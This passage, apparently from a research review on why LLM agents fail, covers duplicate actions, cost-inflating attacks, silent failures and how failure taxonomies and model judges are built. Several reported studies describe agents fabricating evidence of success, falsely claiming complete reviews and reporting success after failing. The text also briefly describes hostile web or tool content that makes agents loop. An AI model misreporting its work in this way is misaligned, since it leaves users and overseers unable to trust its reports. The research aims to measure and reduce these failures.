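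An agent can't completely rule out duplicate actions by checking before it retries. When a payment request times out, it may have been lost, or it may be delayed and arrive an hour later. Until it arrives, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that eventually resends a lost payment will therefore also resend a delayed one, unless it waits more than an hour. If the service guarantees a maximum delay, the agent can wait that long and then check, but few services offer such a guarantee.

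The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. If the service receives two requests with the same key, it acts only once and returns the original result for the second. When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, agents used one in 98 per cent of runs, and duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent. The remaining duplicates occurred because an agent left out the key on its first attempt or changed it on the second.

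Automatic retries that the agent didn't know about reduced the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once, from 72 to 50 per cent. The choice of scaffold otherwise made little difference.

Checkpoints carry the same risk, because restoring an agent's files doesn't undo a payment or an email. Li describes AgentRewind, which restores the agent's history and files but reads the results of earlier outside actions from a log instead of repeating them. Chen and colleagues' system keeps actions that are confirmed to have happened and retries only those confirmed not to have happened. If neither can be confirmed, the system isn't allowed to retry.

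An agent's final message is a poor guide to whether it has duplicated an action. In 90 per cent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. Such a run would count as a valid response in a completion rate, even if the simulated customer had paid twice.

### Loops that an attacker causes

Limits also protect against attackers who try to make an agent waste its owner's money. An agent reads web pages and tool results that other people control, and hostile content can make it repeat calls or fill its history with useless text. The owner pays for the extra tokens even if the agent completes its task.

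Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, measured this with models from six families. In the worst of 243 runs, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. Some growth is normal. In the earlier 44-turn example, which had no attacker, the total was about 420 times the first call. The difference is clearer in cost, since the most expensive attacked run cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive normal one.

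A fixed spending cap stops such a run, but it can also stop a productive one that needs more money. In a test on 24 workflows, 13 succeeded under a cap of ten cents. With a policy that released more money only while the task was making progress, 22 succeeded and none was interrupted before it was complete. The test was small and used only one model, but it suggests that evidence of progress is a better basis for a limit than a fixed amount.

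Chen and colleagues' defence worked best against oversized tool results. With the largest of these, it cut token use by 76.9 per cent, from about 913,000 tokens per task to 211,000, while the success rate fell by three percentage points. Against repeated errors, it reduced token use by only 5.1 per cent. There was less to save, because even the most severe version of these errors raised the unprotected agent's token use by only about a fifth.

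The defence sometimes lowers the success rate. With the largest amount of useless text in the history, it reduced token use by 22.5 per cent, but the agent succeeded only 43 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent without the defence. On ordinary tasks with the same model, the agent succeeded 76 per cent of the time and used almost the same number of tokens with or without the defence.

Few public tools seem to include this kind of protection. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,830 public code repositories for software that connects agents to tools and found signs of a relevant safeguard in only 71. A scaffold can still enforce its own limits, and it is in a better position to do so than a single tool, which has no record of the resources used in the rest of the run.

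## Runs that finish normally with a wrong result

An agent can stay within every limit, format every call correctly and end with a confident message, yet leave the task wrong or undone. The final status of such a run looks the same as that of a success, so someone has to check the answer, the files or the trace to find the mistake. These silent failures take four main forms, only some of which also occur in direct inference.

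| Silent failure | Example | Can it happen in direct inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The agent copies Kenya's nominal growth from a page instead of its real growth | Yes, but the model can't misread a tool result |
| Unfinished task | The agent stops after three countries | Yes, but the model can't stop before opening a file it needs |
| Unwanted side effect | The agent updates one spreadsheet and also changes last year's copy | No, because the model takes no actions |
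| False report of success | The agent reports checking four web pages but opened only two | Yes, though only as an invented claim, since there is no work to misreport |

### Wrong output and damaged files

*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) counted side effects separately from wrong answers. It tested nine models on 1,600 office tasks in seven languages. Each task was for an invented person with a folder of files. In one, the agent worked for a stock manager at a pharmacy in Cardiff and had to compare a delivery note with the stock ledger, record what was missing and leave a note for the pharmacist. Each folder also held 15 to 20 files unrelated to the task, some with very similar names. Agents had 30 steps per task.

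A run was a full success only if it met every requirement of the task and left all other existing files unchanged. Depending on the model, between 10 and 17 per cent of runs met the requirements but damaged something else. In one such run, the agent had to mark a building application as expired in the current year's register. It first made the change in an outdated copy, then found the right file and updated that too. A test that checked only the right file would have counted this run as a success.

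Ranaldi and colleagues also read 400 failed runs. In 25 per cent of them, the agent had edited a file with a name similar to the target's, and in 14 per cent it had stopped after meeting only the first of several requirements. In another 15 per cent, it had used the wrong local conventions, such as a decimal point instead of a decimal comma in an amount.

When each failed run was given a single label, wrong output was the largest category for the stronger models. For the smallest models, the largest category was reaching the step limit, which accounted for 43 per cent of EuroLLM-9B's failures. That figure is probably too low, because EuroLLM-9B reached the limit in 58 per cent of its runs and succeeded in only 10.8 per cent. At least 53 per cent of its failed runs must therefore have reached the limit, and some of these must have been given another label. Few of them would have succeeded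 with a higher limit, since raising it from 30 to 50 steps added at most 1.9 percentage points to the success rate of any of the six models tested.

The published rates also give a minimum for silent failures, which are runs that finished cleanly (the agent itself ended the task) but failed. This minimum is the clean-finish rate minus the success rate. The true rate could be higher because a few successful runs may have ended at the step limit, and the subtraction wrongly counts those as clean finishes.

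| Model | Full success | Reached the step limit | Silent failures, at least | Silent share of failures, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.2% | 10% | 38.8% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 48.8% | 17% | 33.2% | 65% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 48.0% | 19% | 30.0% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 17% | 40.4% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.6% | 25% | 33.4% | 51% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.1% | 34% | 33.9% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5% | 52% | 28.5% | 33% |
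| Qwen-3-4B | 11.6% | 55% | 26.4% | 30% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 10.8% | 58% | 24.2% | 27% |

### How an early mistake spreads

Many failed runs go wrong near the start. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied seven models, each in three scaffolds, on command-line tasks, with 1,184 failed runs and 610 successful ones. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for the runs, and two people independently checked each failed one. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, 12 for the point after which the agent never recovered, and 16 for the first visible sign of trouble, in runs with a median length of 27 steps.

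In one of these runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose version history the program git records. On step 2, its command to move into that folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. Writing files works in any folder, so the error stayed hidden until step 23, when git reported that the agent was not in a repository.

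Zhao and colleagues call this an epistemic error, a mistaken belief that the agent could have avoided with information it already had or could easily have checked. These errors caused 58 per cent of failures overall, and between 44 and 80 per cent in each of the 21 systems. The most common kind, an unchecked assumption about the task or the computer, caused 31 per cent of all failures. Neglecting a stated requirement, which a model can do just as easily in one pass, caused 15 per cent. A lack of knowledge or skill caused 33 per cent, and obstacles in the environment caused most of the rest.

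In 71 per cent of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, and failed attempts took a median of 12. Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but agents acted on them in 92 per cent of the successful runs and 37 per cent of the failed ones.

That gap probably overstates how differently the agents behaved. Successful runs have no cut-off for counting responses, but in failed runs only responses before the point of no return count. In at least half of the failed runs, that point came no more than one step after the decisive error.

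Only 18 per cent of failed runs ended soon after recovery became impossible. In 24 per cent of failed runs, the agent mainly kept repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39 per cent of all wasted steps. In 26 per cent, the agent fabricated evidence of success at some stage. Most of these fabrications (84 per cent) began once recovery was impossible, so the agent was usually hiding a failure that had already happened.

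A second model watching the run would have caught few of these failures in time. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read unfinished runs together with the task's requirements, it recognised only 29 per cent of the runs that were already beyond recovery. It flagged fewer than 9 per cent of failures before the run became unrecoverable.

### Failures on professional tasks

Work that takes an expert days or weeks gives agents more chances to choose a poor method or stop too soon. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that professionals contributed from their own past projects, and categorized the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code.

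| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong strategy | 30% |
| Lack of specialist knowledge | 25% |
| Task abandoned early or deliverables missing | 17% |
| Wrong output format | 10% |
| Faulty code or calculation | 8% |
| Invented data or results | 6% |
| Trouble with a graphical interface | 4% |

An agent can abandon the work and still deliver every file. In one task in the benchmark, the agent had to examine nine chest X-rays and decide which of two readers had correctly marked a collapsed area of lung. It handed in all three required tables, complete for all nine patients, but it had looked closely at only a few images. For the others it relied on the coordinates of the marks and rules of thumb. It scored 0.33 out of 1.

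Sun and colleagues conclude that a lack of specialist knowledge is the main obstacle. Their categories don't support this, because only a quarter of the failures are labelled that way, and the definition of a wrong strategy excludes mistakes caused by not knowing the field. The labels are also uncertain, because one language model summarised each failed run and another chose the category from the summary.

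The breakdown leaves out timeouts, but including them would change it little. Only 4.5 per cent of Claude Code's runs reached the five-hour limit, while Opus 4.7 in Claude Code failed to earn full marks on 87 per cent of tasks.

### False reports of success

A wrong result does more harm when the agent reports it as a success, because the user then has no reason to check. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often this happened in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Of 1,730 failed runs, 36 per cent ended with the agent claiming to have done something it hadn't, such as issuing a refund that wasn't in the database. In 44 per cent, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish or passed the customer to a person. The rest were ambiguous.

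False success made up 45 per cent of failures for the airline and 47 per cent for the shop, but only 3 per cent for the telephone company. In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer could check independently whether a fix had worked. That may explain the low figure, but the telephone tasks differed in other ways too.

Such runs made up 13 per cent of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the lowest and highest shares among the models. Long reasoning didn't prevent these failures in the Qwen model, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

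Advani found the same problem among coding agents that operate simulated apps and record either "success" or "fail" when they finish. Of the failed runs that recorded a result, 76 per cent recorded "success". The share was 88 per cent on the easiest tasks and 70 per cent on the hardest. These figures leave out 3,120 runs that stopped without recording anything.

Other language models were poor at spotting false success in the customer-service transcripts, because they tended to rate a run as successful when its closing message was confident. If reviewers could check only a tenth of all runs, the best of these models would have led them to 13 per cent of the false successes. A much simpler program, trained to recognise word patterns in known cases, would have led them to 72 per cent, although half of the runs it flagged were not false successes. The program also did considerably worse when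 Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on the shop's, or the reverse. Checking the database is more dependable than either method.

### What agents claim to have read

Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents had done the work they reported, regardless of its quality. Twelve models each reviewed up to five collections of files, 20 times per collection. The collections were a software team's list of pending work, a set of mathematical proofs, and three code projects that needed a security audit, an infrastructure review and a release decision. Smyth and colleagues instructed the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews.

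The researchers counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file appeared in a tool result. For the 774 reviews that were incomplete even by this lenient standard, a language model compared the final report with the list of files the agent had read. In 53 per cent of them, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything. It didn't mention the gap in another 27 per cent, and admitted it in only 20 per cent.

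| Model | Incomplete reviews | Of those, claimed to be complete | Of those, gap not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% |
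| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% |

Gemini's figures come from only 40 reviews because it refused the three code projects. Grok rarely made an explicit false claim, but it usually didn't mention the gaps in its work, which could mislead a user just as much.

Reading more files reduced the number of misleading reports, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. GPT-5.6-sol gave a misleading report in 56 per cent of all its reviews, compared with 75 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. Among incomplete reviews, the rates were 95 and 96 per cent. Agents ordered to use sub-agents also covered more files, but 83 to 100 per cent of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, depending on the model.

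Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had read at least part of every file missed 32 per cent. When a collection fits in the context window, direct inference would avoid unread files by including every file in the prompt, but the model could still overlook a defect.

Training may be part of the cause. If grading is based only on the final report, a model can earn the same reward for claiming to have finished a task as for finishing it. OpenAI blamed this kind of grading for false claims by an earlier model, o3, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 94 per cent of their incomplete reviews were misleading. Smyth and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They designed the collections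 to make a thorough review difficult, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates are therefore probably higher than they would be on everyday tasks.

### When a tool changes without warning

Many scaffolds keep notes or earlier conversations so that an agent can reuse what worked before. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a tool has since changed but still accepts requests in the old form. They ran six models with a simulated calendar, task list and mail program, for a total of 12,624 runs.

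In one test, the calendar's participant field was renamed from "attendees" to "guests". An agent that had scheduled an earlier event still used the old name, although its tool description listed the new one. The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and saved an event with no participants. The agent told the user that the event was scheduled.

| The agent's earlier experience | Success with complete documentation | Success with incomplete documentation |
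|---|---|---|
| None | 88–100% | 63% |
| With the current version of the tool | 100% | 100% |
| With a different version | 26–49% | 23% |

Incomplete documentation might list priorities from 1 to 4 without specifying which is the highest. In the task manager Todoist, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and the lowest in others.

When agents with out-of-date experience failed despite complete documentation, they reported success in 347 of 348 runs. Agents with any earlier experience rarely checked the documentation before acting (at most 6 per cent of runs), whether or not the tool had changed. The success rate fell with more experience, from 46 per cent after one earlier task to 26 per cent after ten.

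A notice that the service had changed raised success only from 46 to 50 per cent. An instruction to read the documentation raised it to 99 per cent when placed right beside the user's request, but success stayed at 25 per cent when the documentation was incomplete. The most reliable remedy was having the agent read back the saved record and correct any mistake before it reported. Success then reached 91 per cent with complete documentation and 69 per cent without it, but this took more than twice as many model calls. Missing checks are common enough in teams of agents that MAST, a widely used classification of their failures, has a category for them.

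Xu and colleagues changed only one detail at a time in small artificial services. A real update often changes several things at once, and some of those changes would produce an error that alerts the agent.

### Whether stronger models fail more quietly

As models improve, their failures may shift from structural to silent. The results from Ranaldi and colleagues fit this pattern best, with silent failures making up at least 27 per cent of EuroLLM-9B's failures and at least 76 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

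Much of that increase occurs because silent failures make up a larger share of all failures when other kinds become rarer. As a share of all tasks, the minimum rises only from 24 per cent for EuroLLM-9B to 39 per cent for GPT-5. The two models do differ, because EuroLLM-9B finished cleanly in only 35 per cent of runs and so can't have reached GPT-5's minimum. But the models in between don't follow a steady trend. GPT-4o has the highest minimum, and Llama-3.3-70B's is about the same as GPT-5's.

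In two comparisons between a smaller and a larger version of the same model, the larger version had fewer structural failures, and mostly had more successes in their place. From Qwen-3-4B to Qwen-3-32B, the share of runs that didn't finish cleanly fell by 40 percentage points, while full successes rose by 36 points and the minimum share of silent failures rose by 4. From Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.3-70B, the share that didn't finish cleanly fell by 17 points, while full successes rose by 12 and the minimum share of silent failures rose by 5.

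Other studies give the inference less support. The study of the 21 command-line systems found a correlation of only about 0.27 between a system's success rate and its share of mistaken beliefs, and this falls to 0.16 without one outlier. The study also excluded runs that timed out or crashed, so it can't show a shift away from structural failures. Smyth and colleagues found no link between a model's capability and how often it misrepresented an incomplete review. On the programming tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 left a larger share of its failed runs unsubmitted than the weaker GPT-4o did.

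All of this evidence compares different models instead of following one model as it improves. The models differ in training and maker as well as strength. The tasks that a stronger model fails are also harder, and difficulty can change the mix of failures, as it did for the coding agents in Advani's study. A better test would run successive versions of one model on the same tasks with the same scaffold and follow each task separately, to see whether one that once ended at the step limit now succeeds, finishes with a wrong result or still reaches the limit.

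The experimental evidence is about scaffolds, not models. Fan and colleagues used compaction with a small context window, which kept some bug-fixing runs from overflowing it. Most of those runs still failed, though some may have hit a different limit rather than finishing with a wrong fix.

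## How failure taxonomies are built

A failure taxonomy is a set of failure categories, and researchers build one in two main ways. Some sort runs by how the software ended, which a program can do automatically. Others read the traces and work out categories from what went wrong. Whether a run counts as a loop, a format violation or a wrong answer depends partly on how researchers sort failures.

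### Sorting runs by how they ended

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early test of language-model agents, ran 27 models on eight kinds of task and assigned each run one of five finish reasons. A run was complete if the task ended normally. The other four reasons were that the history exceeded the context window, the output broke the required format, the model chose an action that didn't exist, or the agent reached the turn limit. The turn-limit category also included agents that repeated themselves for many turns. The table shows the percentage of runs with each finish reason.

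| Task | Completed | Context overflow | Invalid format | Invalid action | Turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 |
| Database | 37.9 | 0.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 |
| Card game | 51.2 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Lateral-thinking puzzles | 14.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 |
| Household tasks | 13.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 |
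| Web shopping | 54.9 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
| Web browsing | 56.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 |

A run classed as "completed" may still have failed the task. On the operating-system tasks, 75 per cent of runs completed, but the models' average success rate was 10.8 per cent, so at most about one completed run in seven succeeded. On the household tasks, 13.1 per cent of runs completed and the average success rate was 13.0 per cent, presumably because those runs ended normally only when the agent had done what the task required.

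Overflow was rare largely because the scaffold shortened the message history before each call. It kept the task and dropped the oldest messages after it until the rest came to about 3,500 tokens, then added a note of how many it had left out. Only two models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, overflowed, because their windows held 2,048 tokens. If the table gives all 27 models equal weight, those two must have overflowed in about 47 per cent of their puzzle runs (3.5 × 27 ÷ 2).

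For the other 25 models, trimming prevented a possible overflow but removed information. In a lateral-thinking puzzle, for example, the player asks yes-or-no questions to reconstruct a story. A model that had lost the early answers could easily have kept asking questions until it reached the turn limit, and the table would show only that it had reached the limit.

The scaffold also contributed to the many format errors on the database tasks, because it checked the format strictly and allowed no second attempt. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran these tasks in a scaffold with structured tool calls, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 36.7 to 63.3 per cent. The paper attributes most of the gain to fewer unreadable outputs.

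Sorting runs by how they ended is easy, and anyone who applies the same rules to the same logs gets the same result. But it doesn't show why they ended that way. Liu and colleagues took the high number of runs that reached the turn limit as a sign of weak reasoning and decision-making. That is plausible, but lost messages or a limit that was too low could produce the same count.

### Working out categories from traces

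Researchers usually start with a varied sample of run traces and write free notes on what went wrong in each. They group similar notes, define each group, and revise the definitions until new traces fit the existing groups. Social scientists call this approach grounded theory. Several people then label traces separately using the definitions to check whether they agree, and a language model often labels the remaining traces.

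Grouping the notes takes judgement. Suppose one note on the growth-rate task reads "searched for Turkey twice in a different word order" and another reads "asked for Japan again after a correct report". A researcher could put both under repeated steps or treat the second as a failure between agents.

The best-known taxonomy built this way is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, by Mert Cemri and colleagues. An early workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 failure modes in four groups, drawn from more than 150 tasks in five systems. MAST now has 14 modes in three groups.

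| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements; disobeying the agent's role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
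| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the original analysis covered more than 200 traces from seven systems. System design accounted for 41.77 per cent of failures, misalignment between agents for 36.94 per cent and verification for 21.30 per cent. The dataset has since grown to more than 1,600 traces. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports a later breakdown in which misalignment accounts for 32.3 per cent. Within that group, drifting off the task accounts for 7.4 per cent of failures, failing to ask for clarification for 6.8 per cent and withholding information for 0.8 per cent.

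The categories also depend on which systems the researchers studied. The systems behind MAST had a shared orchestrator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep their information private. It found some failures that have no equivalent in MAST, and it concludes that three MAST modes (lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps) don't arise when each agent has its own context. The conclusion about repeated steps is surprising, because the sub-agents in the growth-rate study started with empty histories and still repeated their searches.

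Researchers can also build a taxonomy from existing ones. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) listed more than sixty categories from 27 papers and merged them into six clusters. They are somewhat reassured by the overlap between different teams' lists, but accept that another team might draw the boundaries differently. Overlap is weaker evidence when one team has borrowed from another. For example, Zhu and colleagues based their categories partly on existing benchmarks, including *AgentBench*, and four of their six categories closely match the finish reasons in *AgentBench*.

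### Measuring agreement between people

Two people who label the same runs will agree on some of them by luck, especially if most runs fall into one category. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the share of runs on which they agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

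Suppose two people each sort the same 100 failed runs into three categories. The first finds 50 format violations, 30 expired limits and 20 wrong answers, and the second finds 60, 20 and 20. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 40 per cent of runs, since 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.40. If they actually agree on 85 per cent, kappa is (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.75.

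Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare failures. Suppose two people each find overflows in five of 100 runs, but only two of those runs are the same. They still agree on 94 runs, the two where both found an overflow and the 92 where neither did. Chance alone would produce 90.5 per cent agreement, so kappa is only 0.37.

Three people tested MAST's definitions by separately labelling 15 traces, and reached a kappa of 0.88. This is very high, but 15 traces may not include any examples of a rare mode such as withholding information, so the test can't show that people recognise every mode equally well. A high kappa also shows only that people apply the definitions in the same way, and they can all mistake a symptom for the cause.

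### Models as judges

Reading long traces by hand is slow, so most large studies use a language model as the judge. Zhu and colleagues gave theirs the complete trace of each failed run, any error message from the software, and the reasons the run had failed its test. The judge chose one or more of six categories and wrote a short justification.

| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| Parsing failure | The output breaks the required format and the scaffold can't read it |
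| Tool invocation error | The agent calls a tool that doesn't exist or gives it invalid parameters |
| Reasoning deficit | The action has a valid form but doesn't make sense for the goal |
| Iteration limit exceeded | The agent doesn't succeed within the allowed turns |
| Context overflow | The history exceeds the token limit and loses some of its text |
| Timeout | A time limit stops the run |

Reasoning deficit was the most common label for three of the four main models, at 52.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, 49.2 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 71.6 per cent for Qwen3-235B. The most common label for DeepSeek-V3.2 was parsing failure, at 37.8 per cent, followed by reasoning deficit at 31.8 per cent. Iteration limits made up 32.4 per cent of GPT-5-mini's labels and 24.5 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Context overflows and timeouts stayed below 5 per cent for every model, but each agent had at most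 20 steps, so few histories grew long enough to fill the context window.

These are percentages of labels rather than of runs. If 100 failed runs all showed a reasoning deficit and 50 of them also reached the limit, the judge would assign 150 labels. Reasoning deficits would then make up 67 per cent of the labels even though they occurred in every run.

The largest category, reasoning deficit, is also the least informative, because it groups errors that a developer would have to fix differently. An agent that misreads a table, stops too early or chooses a poor plan takes actions that are valid in form but wrong for the goal, so the judge can give all three errors this label.

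Zhu and colleagues compared their default judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with human labels on 300 runs and found a kappa of 0.95, almost as high as the 0.97 between two people. But they tested the judge only on whether a run had succeeded, which is much easier to judge than why a run failed.

Judges can disagree about the cause of a failure even when they have the same definitions and material. *MAESTRO* (2026) found this with three models that received each team's final response and the correct answer. They didn't have the traces, which might have settled some cases. Even a trace may contain little evidence of the cause, because many failed runs in that study finished without any error signal. The judgment also depends on which part of the trace the judge reads, and the judge in *SWE-Bench Pro* read only the last 20 turns.

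### Several failures in one run

Most failed runs contain more than one failure. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 traces of an agent that investigates faults in computer systems. It scored the agent by recall, the share of the true causes the agent found. The last two columns of the table show how often the agent checked its conclusion incorrectly. They come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, which covers the same three models.

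| Model | Average recall | Failure modes per failed trace | Incorrect check, failed traces | Incorrect check, successful traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | 94% | 50% |

Sebin and colleagues conclude that the strongest model tends to fail because of one isolated problem, while in the weaker models one error leads to others. The label counts fit this conclusion, but a trace with five labels doesn't necessarily contain a chain of five errors. One mistake can receive several labels, and a judge has more places to find errors in a long trace.

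Incorrect checking was the best predictor of failure for all three models. That link partly follows from the definition, because an agent that checks a wrong conclusion and accepts it has checked incorrectly. Incorrect checking also occurred in half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful traces, and Sebin and colleagues list it as both fatal and recoverable.

Repeating a step is an even less reliable sign of failure. It occurred in over 90 per cent of Kimi-K2's successful runs, since investigating a fault often requires checking the same measurement several times. Gemini repeated steps less often in failed runs than in successful ones, perhaps because it gave up too soon.

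The study also shows that MAST's groups can mislead. MAST classes an action that doesn't match the agent's reasoning as misalignment between agents. The agent in the study worked alone, yet 92 per cent of Kimi-K2's failed traces contained such an action, so someone who looked only at the group totals might mistakenly try to improve communication between agents.

Individual failure modes are more useful for choosing a remedy. Sebin and colleagues report that in earlier work on MAST, better prompts for memory-related failures improved performance by at most about 15.6 per cent. Structural changes, such as adding an agent that reminds the others of the current state or enforcing a stopping rule, improved it by up to 53 per cent.

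### Cause, symptom and final event

A single label can hide how a run's failures are connected. Suppose an agent working on the growth-rate question decides to read a complete statistical yearbook for each country instead of searching for one figure. It loses its place, keeps reopening the same chapters, and eventually fills the context window. The run contains a planning error, a loop and an overflow, and all three labels are correct.

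A record with three separate fields keeps this information. The cause is the first thing that went wrong, the symptom is the visible problem that followed, and the final event is whatever ended the run. Zhu and colleagues describe a real run that can be divided this way. The agent had to name the richest person, according to Forbes, from the country that produces the most expensive tea. It identified the country as China, but the Forbes pages blocked its access.

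| Field | Yearbook example | Forbes run |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A plan to read whole yearbooks | The website blocked the agent |
| Symptom | The agent reopened the same chapters | The agent kept trying Forbes pages and rewording its searches |
| Final event | Context overflow | The agent reached the limit of 20 steps and gave a wrong name |

The final event is the easiest to record because the software can log it. To identify the symptom, someone has to read the trace, and to identify the cause, they often have to judge what would have happened otherwise. For example, a larger context window would let the agent with the yearbooks read for longer but wouldn't improve its plan, and a better plan wouldn't make the Forbes website accessible.

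None of the six *UniACE* categories covers a blocked website. A judge would have to label the Forbes run as an exceeded limit or a reasoning deficit, although the same model found the right answer in five steps when it worked from saved copies of the pages. In another run, the live search engine gave a fighter's birthplace as his hometown, so the agent looked for the mayor of that town and the mayor's spouse. The answer key was based on a different town, so the agent couldn't reach the expected answer. A taxonomy without a category for the environment attributes such failures to the model.

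These cases may be common in web research. GPT-4o-mini's score on one set of research tasks rose from 30.6 to 68.3 per cent when it used saved pages instead of the live web. Blocked pages explain only part of the gain, because Zhu and colleagues also chose the saved pages from the benchmark's references and removed menus and advertisements from them.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Researchers would like a model to find the cause of a failure in a trace. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests this with transcripts of failed runs in which annotators have marked the earliest step that led to the wrong result. One group of transcripts averages nine steps, and another averages 29.

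In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on it in October 2026. The table shows how often each model picked the right step, and how often it at least picked a step by the right agent.

| Model | Right step, short | Right step, long | Right agent, short | Right agent, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 61.9% | 57.1% |
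| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 67.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 82.1% |

Random guessing would find the marked step about 11 per cent of the time in a nine-step transcript and 3 per cent in a 29-step one. The models do much better than chance, but the best of them still missed the marked step in almost half of the short transcripts and three fifths of the long ones. The percentages suggest a test set of about 63 short and 28 long transcripts. If so, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on the long ones by a single transcript.

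The task may also have no single right answer. If an agent gets Kenya wrong on turn 3 and Turkey wrong on turn 6, correcting either turn alone still leaves a wrong answer. Marking the earliest error gives annotators a consistent choice, but it doesn't make the first mistake more important than the second. This problem probably arises often in failed runs with several failure modes.

Zheng and colleagues also examined whether smaller models contain information about the error that doesn't appear in their answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to pick out the marked step. When prompted in the usual ways, Qwen 7B found the right step in at most 14.3 per cent of short transcripts. A probe of its activations found the step in 47.6 per cent, close to the best result for the much larger models.

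They describe this as a gap between the information a model holds internally and what it outputs. But the probe may have learned some of the pattern itself, since it was trained on labelled transcripts from the same benchmark. For instance, if mistakes tend to occur at certain points in these transcripts, a probe could predict them from their position without detecting the errors themselves.

The second method changes the model while it answers, by finding the parts that attend most to the faulty step and strengthening their influence on the output. On short transcripts, this raised the accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen 0.5B, from 23.8 to 38.1 per cent.

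### Failures as users see them

A run can pass every test and still not satisfy the user who requested it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) builds a taxonomy called MANDATE from users' complaints. In this paper, "delegation" means a person handing work to an agent, whereas other studies often use the word for an orchestrator handing work to a sub-agent. A delegation failure is any case in which the agent carries out the work in a way the user didn't expect, excluding cases where it simply couldn't solve the problem.

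They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and began by closely reading 120 that described such failures. They then used a language model to search increasingly large samples for categories they had missed, which helped them find six more. They stopped when a new sample produced no new categories. The final taxonomy has 23 categories in seven groups.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
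|---|---|---|
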